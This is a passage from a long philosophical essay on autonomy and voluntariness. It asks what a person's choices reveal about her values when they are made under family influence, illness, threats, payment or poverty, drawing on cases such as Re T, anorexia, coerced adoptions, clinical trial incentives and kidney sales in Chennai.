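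Some relational accounts are procedural. They judge how a person decides, and allow that she may need other people's support to decide well. Christman and Pugh can both accept this. Substantive accounts add a requirement about what she values or how she regards herself, such as having enough self-respect. Natalie Stoljar doubts that preferences shaped by oppressive norms are autonomous, even when a woman sincerely endorses them. Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy, which are self-determination, self-government and self-authorization. Self-authorization is a person's sense that she is entitled to run her own life. Mackenzie doesn't think people need this sense to govern themselves, but an observer might reasonably look for it in someone who always defers to a parent.

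Egg donation shows why some feminists want more than a procedural test. In *"The angel of the house" in the realm of ART*, Alichniewicz and Michalowska (2013) discuss women whose clinics ask them, partway through fertility treatment, to give eggs to research. If the treatment then fails, a woman who gave away her spare eggs has to repeat the whole procedure, with its risks. Some may agree because they have absorbed the idea that women are naturally self-sacrificing. Erik Malmqvist and Kristin Zeiler argue that such a norm can be so habitual that a woman doesn't notice it guiding her. If so, asking her to reflect on her motives won't help much.

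A substantive test can catch cases that reflection misses, but the observer has to decide which norms are oppressive. Pugh worries that this blurs the line between what is good for a person and what is her own. There is a further difficulty for anyone using the test to learn about values. A woman who gives away her eggs because she grew up believing in self-sacrifice may fail it, and still value self-sacrifice. The test casts doubt on where the value came from, or whether it is good for her, and not on whether she holds it. (Preferences that people form by adjusting to narrow options raise the same problem and get their own section later.)

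### Miss T's refusal

In *Re T*, the courts had to decide whether Miss T, who was unconscious, had refused blood of her own accord or because of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Miss T had gone into hospital after a car accident. Her baby was stillborn and her condition worsened. The Independent's *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency* recounts that her father and the baby's father, neither of them a Witness, asked the court whether the hospital could lawfully give her blood.

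According to the case summary *In re T*, Mr. Justice Ward first found, based on a doctor's evidence, that the patient had not been fully competent when she refused the transfusion, and the hospital gave it to her. At a second hearing, he found that she had been competent but that her refusal did not cover the emergency.

The Independent reported that, on appeal, her father's barrister argued that she had been in turmoil and under her mother's undue influence, and that the doctors had misled her about whether blood substitutes were available. The health authorities' barrister agreed that the mother's influence made the refusal void, but argued that a hospital has no duty to look into a patient's faith or reasons once she has signed a refusal and her doctors believe she is of sound mind.

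Only Miss T and her mother knew what they had said to each other. The mother's barrister appeared on July 30, six days after the Court of Appeal had announced its decision. The refusal therefore has several possible explanations. Miss T may still have believed that blood was forbidden, and her mother may just have reminded her. Or she may not have believed it, but have cared more about her mother's peace of mind than about the risk to herself. Or she may have been too ill to argue. The table gives the verdict each test seems to imply, assuming that she understood what she was refusing.

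| Test | Believed blood was forbidden | Put her mother first | Too ill to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, understanding, no control | Passes | Depends how hard her mother pressed | Fails |
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| History (Christman) | Passes if she would keep the belief knowing where she got it | Passes if she would stand by her devotion | Fails |
| Reasons (Pugh) | Passes if the belief is rational, or a matter of faith, and fits her other commitments | Passes if her devotion does, and her mother didn't manipulate her | Fails |
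| Substantive relational | Depends whether the faith counts as oppressive | Probably fails | Fails |
| Court of Appeal | Refusal probably stands | Refusal invalid | Refusal invalid |

The assumption that she understood is generous, because nobody had read her the form. If her father's barrister was also right about the substitutes, Beauchamp and Childress could dismiss the refusal for lack of understanding without considering control.

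The tests give the most conflicting results for the daughter who put her mother first. Her refusal expresses something she values, and it is clearly her own on Frankfurt's test. An observer would be right to conclude that she was devoted to her mother, but not that she believed blood was forbidden. The judges had reason to be stricter, because her mother seems to have used that devotion to get a decision that could have killed the daughter.

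The Court of Appeal found the patient's refusal invalid because of her mother's influence, and held that the transfusion was lawful because it was in her best interests. Accounts of the judgment differ on whether the judges also thought her too ill to decide. The case note *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)* quotes Lord Donaldson's instruction that doctors should consider whether the patient's capacity was "commensurate with the gravity of the decision". This is a sensible rule about who has the authority to decide, since a mistake about a transfusion can do more harm than a mistake about an everyday choice. But the gravity of a decision doesn't change what the decision shows about a patient's values, except that people may think harder when more is at stake.

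Pugh's ban on irrational beliefs could disqualify the refusal of even a lifelong Jehovah's Witness who has never wavered. Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue that Witnesses' beliefs about blood are irrational because they don't respond to evidence and rest on an inconsistent reading of scripture. They conclude that a refusal based on these beliefs isn't autonomous, although they still wouldn't treat a Witness by force. Pugh replies that religious faith can be a chosen commitment, not a belief about the facts. The believer knows that the evidence is lacking but has reasons to commit anyway.

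This allows the reflective Jehovah's Witness's refusal to count as his own, but not the refusal of a Witness who simply takes it as fact that a transfusion will deprive him of eternal life. The second Witness's refusal may fail Pugh's test, but it is still excellent evidence of what he values.

### Anorexia and values attributed to illness

Anorexia nervosa is a hard case for tests that rely on endorsement. Pugh, citing interviews with patients about treatment by Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues, observes that people with such disorders often identify with the behavior that doctors consider a symptom. Some patients may see the desire not to eat as part of who they are. They are more like Beatrice than Jane. If the illness produced both the wish to be thin and the patient's approval of that wish, Frankfurt's test still counts her refusal of food as her own.

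Tan and colleagues conclude that patients with anorexia can lack the capacity to refuse treatment, because their refusals rest on "pathological values". Pugh finds this circular. Placing great importance on low weight is one of the signs doctors use to diagnose anorexia, so calling the value pathological only repeats the diagnosis and doesn't explain why a patient can't hold the value as her own.

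The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual refers to the "undue influence" of weight or shape on how patients judge themselves, so someone has to decide how much influence is too much. An assessor who decided this by how he himself ranks thinness against survival would be judging the patient by his own values. He could use the same method to overrule Isobel for placing too much importance on loneliness.

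The official guidance on England's Mental Capacity Act offers another explanation, that a patient's compulsion not to eat may be too strong for her to ignore. In *Re E*, a judge applied a similar idea when he found that the patient could not weigh the pros and cons of eating, because the need not to gain weight "overpowers all other thoughts".

Pugh doubts that the strength of a consideration can determine whether a choice is a person's own. He imagines Sue, who gets one very mild headache a year and hears of experimental brain surgery that might cure it but kills 90 percent of patients. She can't ignore the risk of death, and her inability to ignore it is perfectly rational. To show that a patient with anorexia is different from Sue, an assessor needs evidence that the illness distorts how the patient weighs her reasons, not just evidence that one reason always outweighs the others.

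Jillian Craigie, another philosopher, looks for such evidence in what recovered patients say. They seem to regret what they valued rather than a failure to act on it, since they pursued thinness very effectively. Craigie thinks that if such regret proved consistent, it would support the claim that the illness distorts patients' reasoning. She also points to some patients' inner conflict about thinness and to signs of impaired emotional responses in their decision-making.

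Pugh has some sympathy with this approach but thinks regret is weak evidence. People regret tattoos they freely chose at 20. The regrets of recovered patients may also be unrepresentative, since they leave out everyone who died or is still ill. And we can't put a patient's later values ahead of her earlier ones without some independent reason to think the earlier ones weren't hers.

The inner conflict seems more promising, because it exists while the patient is ill, and an assessor can find it without deciding how much thinness ought to matter. There is also some evidence that people with anorexia think rigidly. If a patient were just as rigid about choices unrelated to food or weight, that would suggest a general distortion. An assessor could then apply Christman's rule against distorted reflection without first condemning what the patient values.

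Observers can also easily attribute a refusal to the wrong value. Pugh describes Keira, who is 43, has had severe anorexia for years, and is now at risk of organ failure. Repeated courses of therapy have failed. She might refuse food because being thin matters more to her than living, or because she sees no end to the illness and doesn't want more treatment. The refusal looks the same either way, but many people without anorexia would understand the second reason. Pugh leans towards respecting a refusal if it fits with the rest of what the patient values, though he says the case needs far more argument.

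### The circularity problem

Pugh's test requires an observer to know what Miss T valued before deciding whether the refusal was her own, but the refusal was supposed to help show what she valued. Frankfurt's and Christman's tests have the same problem, because the observer has to know which motives she endorsed or would have endorsed. Beauchamp and Childress avoid it by leaving her values out of their test, but a choice may then pass without expressing any of her values.

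The best reply is to learn about the patient's values from other times and settings. Natalie Banner and George Szmukler propose a method called radical interpretation, in which clinicians compare a decision with the rest of the patient's beliefs, values and conduct. If the decision doesn't fit, or the doctor thinks it unwise, that is a reason to ask more questions, not to overrule her. Pugh would want to know whether a Jehovah's Witness follows the other teachings of his faith. The judges in Miss T's case had the hospital's notes and what she had told her father a few weeks earlier.

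Some invented figures show how the reply works. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Miss T believed blood was forbidden. Suppose also that after a talk like the one she had with her mother, 95 percent of patients with that belief would refuse blood, and so would 70 percent of those without it. Her refusal then raises the observer's estimate only to about 25 percent. Now suppose the observer learns that she also refused blood some years earlier, when her mother was abroad and played no part in the decision. If 80 percent of believers would have refused then, compared with 5 percent of other patients, the estimate rises to 84 percent.

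The observer never had to assume what she valued, so his reasoning isn't circular. But the earlier refusal alone would have taken him to 80 percent, and the refusal in hospital added only four points. An observer who can show that a doubtful choice was the person's own will often have learned most of what he knows about her values from other evidence.

The other evidence also has to come from different conditions. Miss T refused blood twice, but both times she had just been alone with her mother, so the second refusal added little to the first, and even ten refusals under the same conditions would not have added much more.

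Comparing a choice with a person's past also counts against people whose values change. Pugh expects autonomous changes of character to be gradual, with each new value fitting in among the old ones. But some people return to a childhood faith when they think they are dying, and a sincere return might look much like what happened to Miss T. To tell the two apart, a doctor would have to talk to the patient at length without her family there, and Pugh admits that medical teams may not have time for this with everyone.

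The reply is weakest for someone who has never lived under other conditions. Miss T's judges could look at her life away from her mother's influence. A woman who has had anorexia since she was 13 may have no adult values from before the illness to compare with her refusal, and someone who has never lived outside a controlling family may have no values formed outside it. Like the shopper whose milk ration was never lifted, either of them may choose consistently without showing what she would choose if she were free.

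## Choices made under threats and inducements

An observer can allow for the effect of a threat on someone's choice more easily than the effect of a lifetime in a controlling family, because a threat attaches a particular penalty to refusing a particular demand. An offer has much the same form, but with a reward for agreeing. Most people think that serious threats make consent invalid and that offers usually don't, so philosophers have worked hard to distinguish the two.

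### Threats, offers and baselines

Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. Both definitions need a baseline to compare the outcome with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article began the modern debate, described two. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. The two usually classify a proposal the same way. Strangers don't normally shoot people for keeping their wallets, and they have no right to, so "your money or your life" is a threat on either baseline.

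What would normally happen differs from what morality requires in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if, and only if, the slave does a certain task.

| Baseline | Without the proposal | If the slave refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What normally happens | A beating | No worse off than usual | Offer |
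| What morality requires | No beating, and no owner | Worse off than he should be | Threat |

Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the life morality requires to the life he has, so the owner is threatening him.

The same puzzle can arise in a clinic. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that he will approve her claim for welfare benefits only if she agrees to sterilization. This is an offer relative to what she could expect if claims like hers normally fail, but a threat relative to what she is owed if she has a right to the money. He tells her neighbor, who already receives the same benefits, that she will lose them unless she agrees too, which is a threat on both baselines. Yet both women are choosing between surgery with benefits and neither, so agreeing would show the same preference in each case, whichever baseline is used.

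The baseline matters more when the observer asks what the woman would choose without the pressure, because "without the pressure" could describe two situations. In one, the doctor never makes his proposal, and she gets neither the surgery nor the benefits. In the other, he treats her as he should, so she gets her benefits and can decide about the surgery separately. Only the second situation would show whether she wants the operation for its own sake.

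Under Alan Wertheimer's influential theory, a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves her no reasonable choice but to accept, and the proposer would violate her rights, or fail in a duty to her, if she refused. Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, illustrates this with a lifeguard who demands a large payment before he will rescue a swimmer. The lifeguard coerces her because rescuing her is his job. A prosecutor who offers to drop a serious charge in return for a guilty plea to a lesser one doesn't coerce the defendant, who has no right to escape prosecution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer accepted several baselines, with the choice between them depending on the issue at stake.

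Pugh objects that a threat can affect how voluntary a choice is without violating anyone's rights. He imagines a justly imprisoned man who decides not to escape because the warden would take away his entertainment privileges. The warden is entitled to do this, so on Wertheimer's test nobody has coerced the prisoner. Blackmail is also a problem for the test. In one of Kiener's examples, someone threatens to report a man's crimes to the police unless the man joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but most people would call the threat coercive.

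Wertheimer's theory would be a poor guide to which choices are evidence of a person's values, whatever its merits as a test of consent. An observer who discarded only the choices that it counts as coerced would keep the prisoner's choice, and might conclude that he was content to stay in prison. Theories that leave morality out, such as Joel Feinberg's, suit the observer better, because in them coercion depends on how bad the person thinks her alternatives are and how much pressure she feels. But Kiener notes that defenders of such theories often admit that the theories can't directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid.

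### Coercion, manipulation and persuasion

People also influence one another without threats or offers. In *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare*, Osamor and Grady (2018) compare persuasion, coercion and manipulation using the example of a woman who has had a mastectomy and is deciding whether to have breast reconstruction. Her partner persuades her if he gives her reasons and facts, such as telling her that she will feel more at ease with her body because he knows how much her appearance means to her. He coerces her if he threatens to leave unless she has the surgery, although Wertheimer would probably not call this coercion, since the partner has a right to leave. Manipulation falls between persuasion and coercion. On Faden and Beauchamp's definition, he manipulates her if he changes her actual choices without coercion, or her perception of them without persuasion.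 He might limit what he will help pay for, or hint that he may find her less attractive without the operation.

Persuasion weakens the inference least and may improve it, since a woman who has heard good reasons is better able to choose by her own values. Manipulation can weaken it more than a threat does, because a woman who agreed under threat knows about the threat and can tell someone later, while a woman whose partner misled her about the alternatives may not know she was misled. If an observer asks her why she chose surgery, she will answer sincerely, but her answer will rest on a false picture of her options.

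### What compliance shows

Let L be the loss a person would suffer, by her own standards, from complying with a threat, and H the harm she expects if she refuses. If she only weighs the two against each other, she complies when L is smaller than H and refuses when L is larger. Compliance therefore gives an upper bound on L but no lower bound.

Suppose a man threatens to break a woman's $800 window unless she takes down a political sign, and she takes it down. If the window is all she fears for and she is sure he means it, displaying the sign was worth less than $800 to her. It may have been worth $750 or $5. She may have been tired of the sign and already planning to take it down that afternoon, in which case displaying it had negative value to her.

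The ceiling also depends on how likely she thought he was to carry out the threat. If she thought there was only a one-in-four chance that he would break the window, the expected harm was $200, and giving in suggests that the sign was worth less than that to her. The inference also requires that she complied because of the threat. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over his money out of pity for the robber, so his compliance is not evidence of how he weighs money against being shot.

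When someone gives in to a threat, we learn that they cared less about what they gave up than about avoiding the threatened harm. This tells us little if the harm was terrible, but a lot if it was trivial. For example, a woman who takes down a sign to save a $5 flowerpot can't have cared much about displaying the sign.

In principle, someone could narrow the estimate by varying the threat. After the woman gives in over an $800 window, he threatens $400 worth of damage, and she keeps the sign up. She then gives in at $600, refuses at $500 and gives in at $550. Each of the four new threats halves the range of possible values, which leaves the sign worth between $500 and $550 to her.

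Nobody could properly run this experiment, because each step involves threatening to wrong her, and she would soon stop believing the threats unless the experimenter sometimes broke a window. The results would also become harder to interpret with each threat. By the third, she would have reason to refuse just to discourage a fourth, so her refusal would reflect her determination to be left alone as well as her attachment to the sign.

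An observer can sometimes compare people who already face different penalties. Pugh discusses jurisdictions that offer some sex offenders a much shorter sentence if they agree to chemical castration, a drug treatment that reduces sex drive. An offender who agrees shows that he minds the drug less than the extra years in prison. One could compare men who would save two years with men who would save ten, but courts don't assign sentences at random, so the two groups probably differ in other ways. Assigning sentences by lottery would solve this statistical problem, but it would be grossly unethical.

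### The mothers who surrendered their babies

About 1.5 million American women placed babies for adoption outside the family between 1945 and 1973, according to *The Insult of Involuntary Adoption and the Moral Seriousness of MOTHERHOOD* (Watson, 2025). The period ended with *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that legalized abortion nationwide. Families and social convention put unmarried women under heavy pressure to give up their babies, and many had no money to raise a child alone.

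Watson interviewed Maureen Paul, who became pregnant in 1969 as a 19-year-old student. Paul tried to arrange an illegal abortion, but the family friend she asked for the $300 told her parents. Her father took her to a hospital to request a legal one, and the hospital's committee refused. He then told her to marry her boyfriend or hide in a home for unwed mothers. The couple left for Canada, where they got a telegram from her sister saying that her father would call the police unless they married by Tuesday, so they married. Her husband pushed for adoption, and she gave the baby up after becoming convinced that he wouldn't help raise a child.

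A married woman had consented on paper to an adoption. Paul describes it differently: "No, I chose abortion." Her consent showed only that she preferred adoption to raising the child in the circumstances she faced.

Gauthier, drawing on the legal scholar Mark Kelman, recommends listing the option that circumstances had ruled out alongside the ones on offer. This is useful here because different women were missing different options. Paul preferred abortion, then adoption, then raising the child. Janet Mason Ellerby, another teenage mother of the period, felt she had "no choice but to surrender the infant whom I loved instantly". Presumably her first choice was to keep the baby, with enough support. Both women agreed to adoption, although Paul didn't want to become a mother at 19 and Ellerby wanted her child.

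Extra time to reconsider wouldn't have made their consent much more informative about their values, because a waiting period can show that a decision is stable but can't restore an option the law has removed. The adoption agency gave Paul several weeks after the birth to change her mind. She remembers silently begging the baby not to go, while knowing that she couldn't change her mind and didn't want to.

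Watson calls the effect of abortion bans "legislative coercion" because legislators, unlike a blizzard, choose what they do. Whether that label fits depends on the baseline we compare the ban with. In 1969 a ban took nothing from Paul that women in her position could normally expect to have. On the moral baseline, it coerced her only if she had a right to an abortion, which is what the two sides of the abortion debate disagree about. Whether or not she had that right, her consent to adoption is no evidence that she preferred it to abortion.

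The mothers' later testimony can reveal which option a woman was missing, and it comes when the people who pressed her have less power over her. But memories change, and so do the ideas people use to make sense of them. Paul joined a women's consciousness-raising group in Seattle, which she says brought things into focus, and later became a doctor who performed roughly 100,000 abortions. The group may have helped her recognize what she had wanted in 1969, or it may have changed how she remembers it.

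Her account rests on more than memory. Her attempt to borrow $300 and her family's request to the hospital both came before the adoption, the women's movement and her career. They are the best evidence that she wanted an abortion at the time. Ellerby's love for her baby is harder to check because a feeling doesn't leave that kind of evidence.

An observer also can't infer what a person wanted from how things turned out. The daughter Paul gave up for adoption found her in 1990, and the two have been close ever since. Paul can love her daughter and still say that she had wanted an abortion. In 1972, Paul became pregnant again after more or less intentionally not using birth control. She was living in a women's collective that would share the work, and she raised the child. The adoption was therefore poor evidence that she didn't value motherhood.

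It is also hard to generalize from the women who told their stories. Ann Fessler collected oral histories from mothers who had surrendered babies, and none of them had been able to forget. Women who were at peace with the decision, or who found it too painful to discuss, may have been less likely to give an interview.

Between 1970, when abortion became legally available in four states, and 1975, the number of women placing babies for adoption with nonrelatives fell by 63 percent among white women and 10 percent among nonwhite women. If nothing else had changed, this would suggest that most of the white women who placed babies in 1970 would have done something else given the chance. But attitudes to single mothers were probably changing too, and the figures don't separate women who had abortions from women who kept their babies. The figures support mothers' claims that many adoptions depended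 on a lack of alternatives, but they don't show which mothers this was true of.

### Paying people to take part in research

Researchers can't vary threats to find out how much someone minds something (L), but they can vary rewards. A person accepts a payment when it is larger than L, so researchers can estimate L by raising the payment until she agrees. However, the money itself may distort the estimate. Ethics committees often limit payments for clinical trials because they fear that a large sum will lead people to discount the risks, a problem known as undue inducement.

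Pugh describes a 2006 trial that offered eight healthy volunteers £2,000 each to test a new antibody. The six who received it quickly developed severe immune reactions. The consent form allowed volunteers to leave at any time without giving a reason, but they would lose the payment if they did. The £2,000 was an offer to people deciding whether to join, but it worked more like a penalty for leaving once they were in the trial. The case is weak evidence that money blinds people to danger, because the researchers had tested the drug in animals and started with 1/500 of the highest animal dose, so the volunteers had little reason to expect what happened.

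Scott Halpern and colleagues (2021) tested the worry directly in two randomized trials that varied how much people were offered to join a real clinical trial. The Hospitalist (2021) reported that the first payment trial involved 654 people with major depression who were being recruited for a study of ways to quit smoking. The second involved 642 hospital patients eligible for a study that used a game to encourage walking.

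| Study | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 22% joined | 36% joined for $200 | 47% joined for $500 |
| Walking in hospital | 45% joined | 48% joined for $100 | 43% joined for $300 |

Because the groups were comparable, the smoking results give a rough distribution of L. About 22 percent of patients would join without payment, another 14 percent needed up to $200, and 11 percent needed between $200 and $500. The remaining 53 percent wouldn't join even for $500. In the walking study, payment made no detectable difference. Halpern suggested that that study was less risky and its patients were more willing to begin with, leaving fewer people for the money to sway. Still, more than half refused $300, so a few hundred dollars apparently couldn't outweigh whatever put them off.

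Higher enrollment alone doesn't show undue inducement, since payment is supposed to attract people. Halpern and colleagues looked at how the effect of payment varied with perceived risk. Normally, patients who think a study is risky should be less likely to join. If money leads them to discount risk, perceived risk should deter them less as the payment rises.

In *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) work out how large an effect the researchers would have counted as undue inducement. Suppose that, without payment, 40 percent of patients who see little risk join a trial, but only 25 percent of those who see a high risk do. With payment, 40 percent of both groups join. Perceived risk then halves the odds of joining without payment, from 2 to 3 down to 1 to 3, but has no effect with payment. The ratio between the two effects is 2, which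 was the researchers' threshold. The researchers concluded that there was no undue inducement because their data ruled out an effect that large.

Ngo and colleagues object that the threshold is arbitrary. If 26 percent of the worried, unpaid patients had joined instead of 25, the same pattern would have counted as acceptable. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it matters less given the results, because a much stricter threshold would have led to the same conclusion. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 1.15 in one trial and 0.99 in the other. In the same terms, 1.15 would mean a fall from 40 percent to about 37 percent without payment and no fall with payment.

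Their objection about definitions is more serious. Some bioethicists think undue inducement happens when money changes how risky a study *seems*. A patient who had talked himself into believing the study was safe would report a low risk and join, and the test would not detect the undue inducement. Halpern and colleagues checked for this and found that the size of the payment had no significant effect on perceived risk or time spent reading about the risks. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (2026) cites other research with similar results, and some suggesting that large payments make people more cautious, possibly because they take the high pay as a sign of danger.

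Both studies were low-risk, however, and the largest payment was $500, so the results can't show how people would respond to $10,000 for a dangerous drug trial. More than 70 percent of participants in every smoking group and more than 93 percent in every walking group reported no coercion, but the researchers couldn't ask those who had declined to join.

The trials also tested whether payment mainly attracts poor people, and found no evidence that it does. In a later analysis of the same data, *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrollment between Black and White patients. They suggest that payment may remove barriers that are more common among Black patients. If so, refusing to join an unpaid study is weaker evidence of a lack of interest than it seems,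 because the person may be interested in the research but unable to afford a day off work.

### Whether payment can coerce without a threat

Many people on ethics committees think that payment can be coercive as well as distorting. In a survey of committee members and others who work on research with human subjects, 65 percent agreed that payment coerces people if it gets them to take part when they otherwise wouldn't. By that standard, Halpern's $500 coerced about a quarter of the patients offered it in the smoking trial, and nearly every employer would be coercing its staff. *Misconceptions about coercion and undue influence* (Largent, Grady and colleagues, 2013) argues that payment is never coercive, because coercion requires a threat of harm and payment is an offer.

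Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, think the committees are partly right that payment can be coercive. They accept that coercion makes consent invalid only when it involves a threat to violate someone's rights. But they also describe "coercion as subjection", which is bad for a person even when her consent is valid. It occurs when she acts because it is her only way to avoid something she finds unacceptable, someone else got her to act by helping to make it her only way, and that person is motivated at least partly by aims that don't move her.

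They apply this to a blood pressure study that offers $100 to people living on less than a dollar a day. The researchers want data, while the participants want to feed their children and have no other way to do it. Their poverty may force them to serve a purpose they don't share, even though nobody has threatened them. American students who accept $5,000 to catch flu for a study are different, because most could take on more debt or find a dull job instead. Patients dying of a rare disease may have no good alternative to joining a study, but those who badly want to help future patients share the researchers' main aim.

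The philosopher Scott Anderson replies that this stretches the concept of coercion too far. He holds that a coercer must have deliberately removed a person's acceptable alternatives in order to control her, which the blood pressure researchers did not do. Millum and Garnett (2020) answer in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* that their account keeps a strict category for threats that violate rights, and that how widely to use the word "coercion" is ultimately a question of language.

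Anderson seems right that the researchers aren't to blame for the participants' poverty, and using one word for both the researchers and an armed robber can cause confusion. But Millum and Garnett's conditions are still useful for learning about the participants' values. The first identifies the people whose agreement reveals least about what they value, and the third is a reminder that joining a study doesn't show that someone cares about the research.

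They also deny that a larger payment is more coercive, which many committee members would find surprising. In their view, a person is subjected to someone else's will by how bad her alternative is, and if researchers go ahead with the blood pressure study, they should pay generously to make up for it. A committee that cut the payment from $100 to $10 might hope to recruit only people with a real interest in the study. But $10 is still more than ten days' income for these participants, so the desperate would probably join anyway and receive $90 less.

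## Choices made in poverty or for lack of care

Poverty, or a shortage of home care or affordable housing, can take away a person's options without anyone threatening her or offering her anything. An observer who knows about a threat at least knows which penalty to allow for, but when the cause is poverty, he first has to work out which options are missing.

### A choice with one option missing

Suppose an older man needs help with washing and dressing. He might want to move into a nursing home, stay at home without help, or stay at home with a daily carer. His town has no carers, so he can choose only between the first two. The table lists every order in which he might rank the three options and what he would choose in each case.

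| His ranking, best first | His choice when there are no carers |
|---|---|
| Carer, nursing home, alone | Nursing home |
| Nursing home, carer, alone | Nursing home |
| Nursing home, alone, carer | Nursing home |
| Carer, alone, nursing home | Alone |
| Alone, carer, nursing home | Alone |
| Alone, nursing home, carer | Alone |

If he moves into the nursing home, an observer can rule out the last three rankings. In the three that remain, the carer comes first once, second once and last once. If the observer began by thinking all six rankings equally likely, the chance that the man would most like a carer is one in three both before and after he chooses. His choice shows how he ranks the two available options, but not where he ranks the carer. Where home care isn't available, a town that measured demand for it by counting the people who had chosen it would find none.

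Observers can learn more by adding assumptions, for example that anyone living at home would rather have a carer than manage alone. If the man stays at home alone, only one ranking then fits, and it puts the missing carer first. If he moves into the nursing home, two rankings still fit, and the observer can't tell whether he would have preferred a carer. The assumption could also be wrong about a man who hates having strangers in the house.

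Some economists would call the man better off in the nursing home simply because he chose it. An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) applies the same definition of "better off" to someone who repeatedly provides sexual services to avoid a beating. According to the essay, she acts voluntarily and is better off by that definition, but only in the sense that she chose this from the alternatives she had.

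### When no alternative is acceptable

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti has a stricter view of voluntary choice. She holds that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative, even if nobody is threatening her. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* quotes her comparison between a man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who accepts any wage to avoid severe hardship. In her view, neither choice is voluntary, for the same reason.

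Olsaretti's standard of acceptability is objective. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) gives the example of an unacceptable option that would leave someone without food, water or shelter. A man who thinks only champagne is acceptable to drink still chooses champagne voluntarily, because drinking water instead would not harm him.

A person's reason for choosing matters as well as her options. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) recounts Olsaretti's example of two women who stay in their cities. Daisy wants to leave but would die crossing the surrounding desert. Wendy couldn't get past the fence around her city, but she is content there and doesn't want to leave. Daisy stays non-voluntarily and Wendy voluntarily, although neither has a good alternative. An observer who knew only their options couldn't tell which woman liked where she lived.

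Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the person believes. On Olsaretti's account, Kiener's robbery victim, who thought the gun was fake and paid out of pity, acted voluntarily. In Colburn's reverse case, Hilda, a bank manager, opens the safe because she wrongly thinks the robber's gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily even though she could safely have refused.

Olsaretti mainly wants to decide when people should bear the bad consequences of their choices. In her reply to Colburn, also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, she says they should only if they chose voluntarily. But her test of voluntariness is close to what an observer needs to infer someone's values. As Bornschein explains it, someone who would starve without a particular job still takes it voluntarily if she would have taken it even with acceptable alternatives. An observer who could establish that would know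 that something about the job appealed to her.

Colburn thinks the test needs an exception for moral choices. A strong swimmer who sees a drowning baby may feel that no alternative to jumping in is acceptable, yet the rescue is surely voluntary. Colburn counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser, or people whose well-being she treats as her own. On this version, a mother who takes a dangerous job only because her children would otherwise starve acts non-voluntarily, even though, as with Janet's job, she values feeding them.

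Bornschein objects that if non-voluntary agreements had no legal force, very poor people could no longer make binding contracts, even with each other, which would make it harder for them to escape poverty. This is a good reason not to void their contracts, but it doesn't make the contracts better evidence of what they want.

### Research clinics and the "empty choice"

Jill Fisher, who studies clinical trials in the United States, introduced the term "structural coercion" for the way social conditions can push people into medical research. Regulators look for researchers who threaten or unduly tempt participants. Fisher argued in 2013 that this misses people who join because they have no other way to get health care or an income. These people may understand the study perfectly well and still lack other options.

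In *The ‘empty choice’*, Kingori (2015) examined the same problem at two research sites in East and West Africa. Between 2007 and 2014, Kingori observed nurses, doctors and fieldworkers at work and held 11 group discussions and 42 long interviews. An illustrator drew a scene from the workers' accounts and revised it until they broadly agreed it was accurate. In the drawing, mothers queue for hours at a government clinic where one exhausted nurse is vaccinating babies. A research clinic on the same grounds sees mothers immediately and gives them chairs.

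Kingori suggested adding to the drawing a fieldworker inviting a mother to join a study. The staff objected because they thought this made them look coercive. They wanted the drawing to show that the problem was the difference between the clinics. One research doctor said of recruiting mothers who had already lost children for lack of a bed net or antibiotics, "I don't have to do anything to coerce her!"

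As in the blood pressure study, joining doesn't show an interest in the research. A mother who enrolls her child shows only that she prefers the research clinic's care, with the study attached, to queueing for government care. We can't learn from Kingori's study how many mothers also cared about the research, because it reports what the staff thought. Staying in a study is equally hard to interpret. Patients with HIV may dislike a study but stay because leaving would cut off their drugs.

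The staff disagreed about what to do. One senior researcher wanted to pay participants a local wage, so that Africans would no longer work for research for free. That seems fairer than paying nothing, but it would give people another reason to enroll that is unrelated to the research. Kingori wants the institutions that run these studies to help strengthen local health systems. If the government clinic were as good as the research clinic, joining a study would be much better evidence that someone wanted to take part.

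### Selling a kidney in Chennai

People who sell a kidney to pay a debt face a similar problem, and they can't undo the choice. *Economic and Health Consequences of Selling a Kidney in India* (Goyal et al., 2002) surveyed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. Of these, 96 percent had sold to pay off debts. The sellers received an average of $1,070.

Three-quarters of the sellers were still in debt at the time of the survey, and average family income had fallen by a third since the sale. About 86 percent said their health had got worse, and 79 percent said they would not recommend that others sell a kidney.

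These people gave their advice after they knew how things had turned out, so it doesn't show that most of them had never really wanted to sell. When they sold, they presumably preferred losing a kidney and clearing their debts to keeping the kidney and the debts. Many of them lost the kidney and stayed in debt, an outcome they had not chosen and might well have refused.

A seller who regrets the sale may not have changed his values. If a man sold a kidney to free his family from debt and is still in debt, the concern that led him to sell also gives him reason to warn others against it. His regret is good evidence that he expected a better result, but weak evidence that he cared more about his kidney at the time than the sale suggests.

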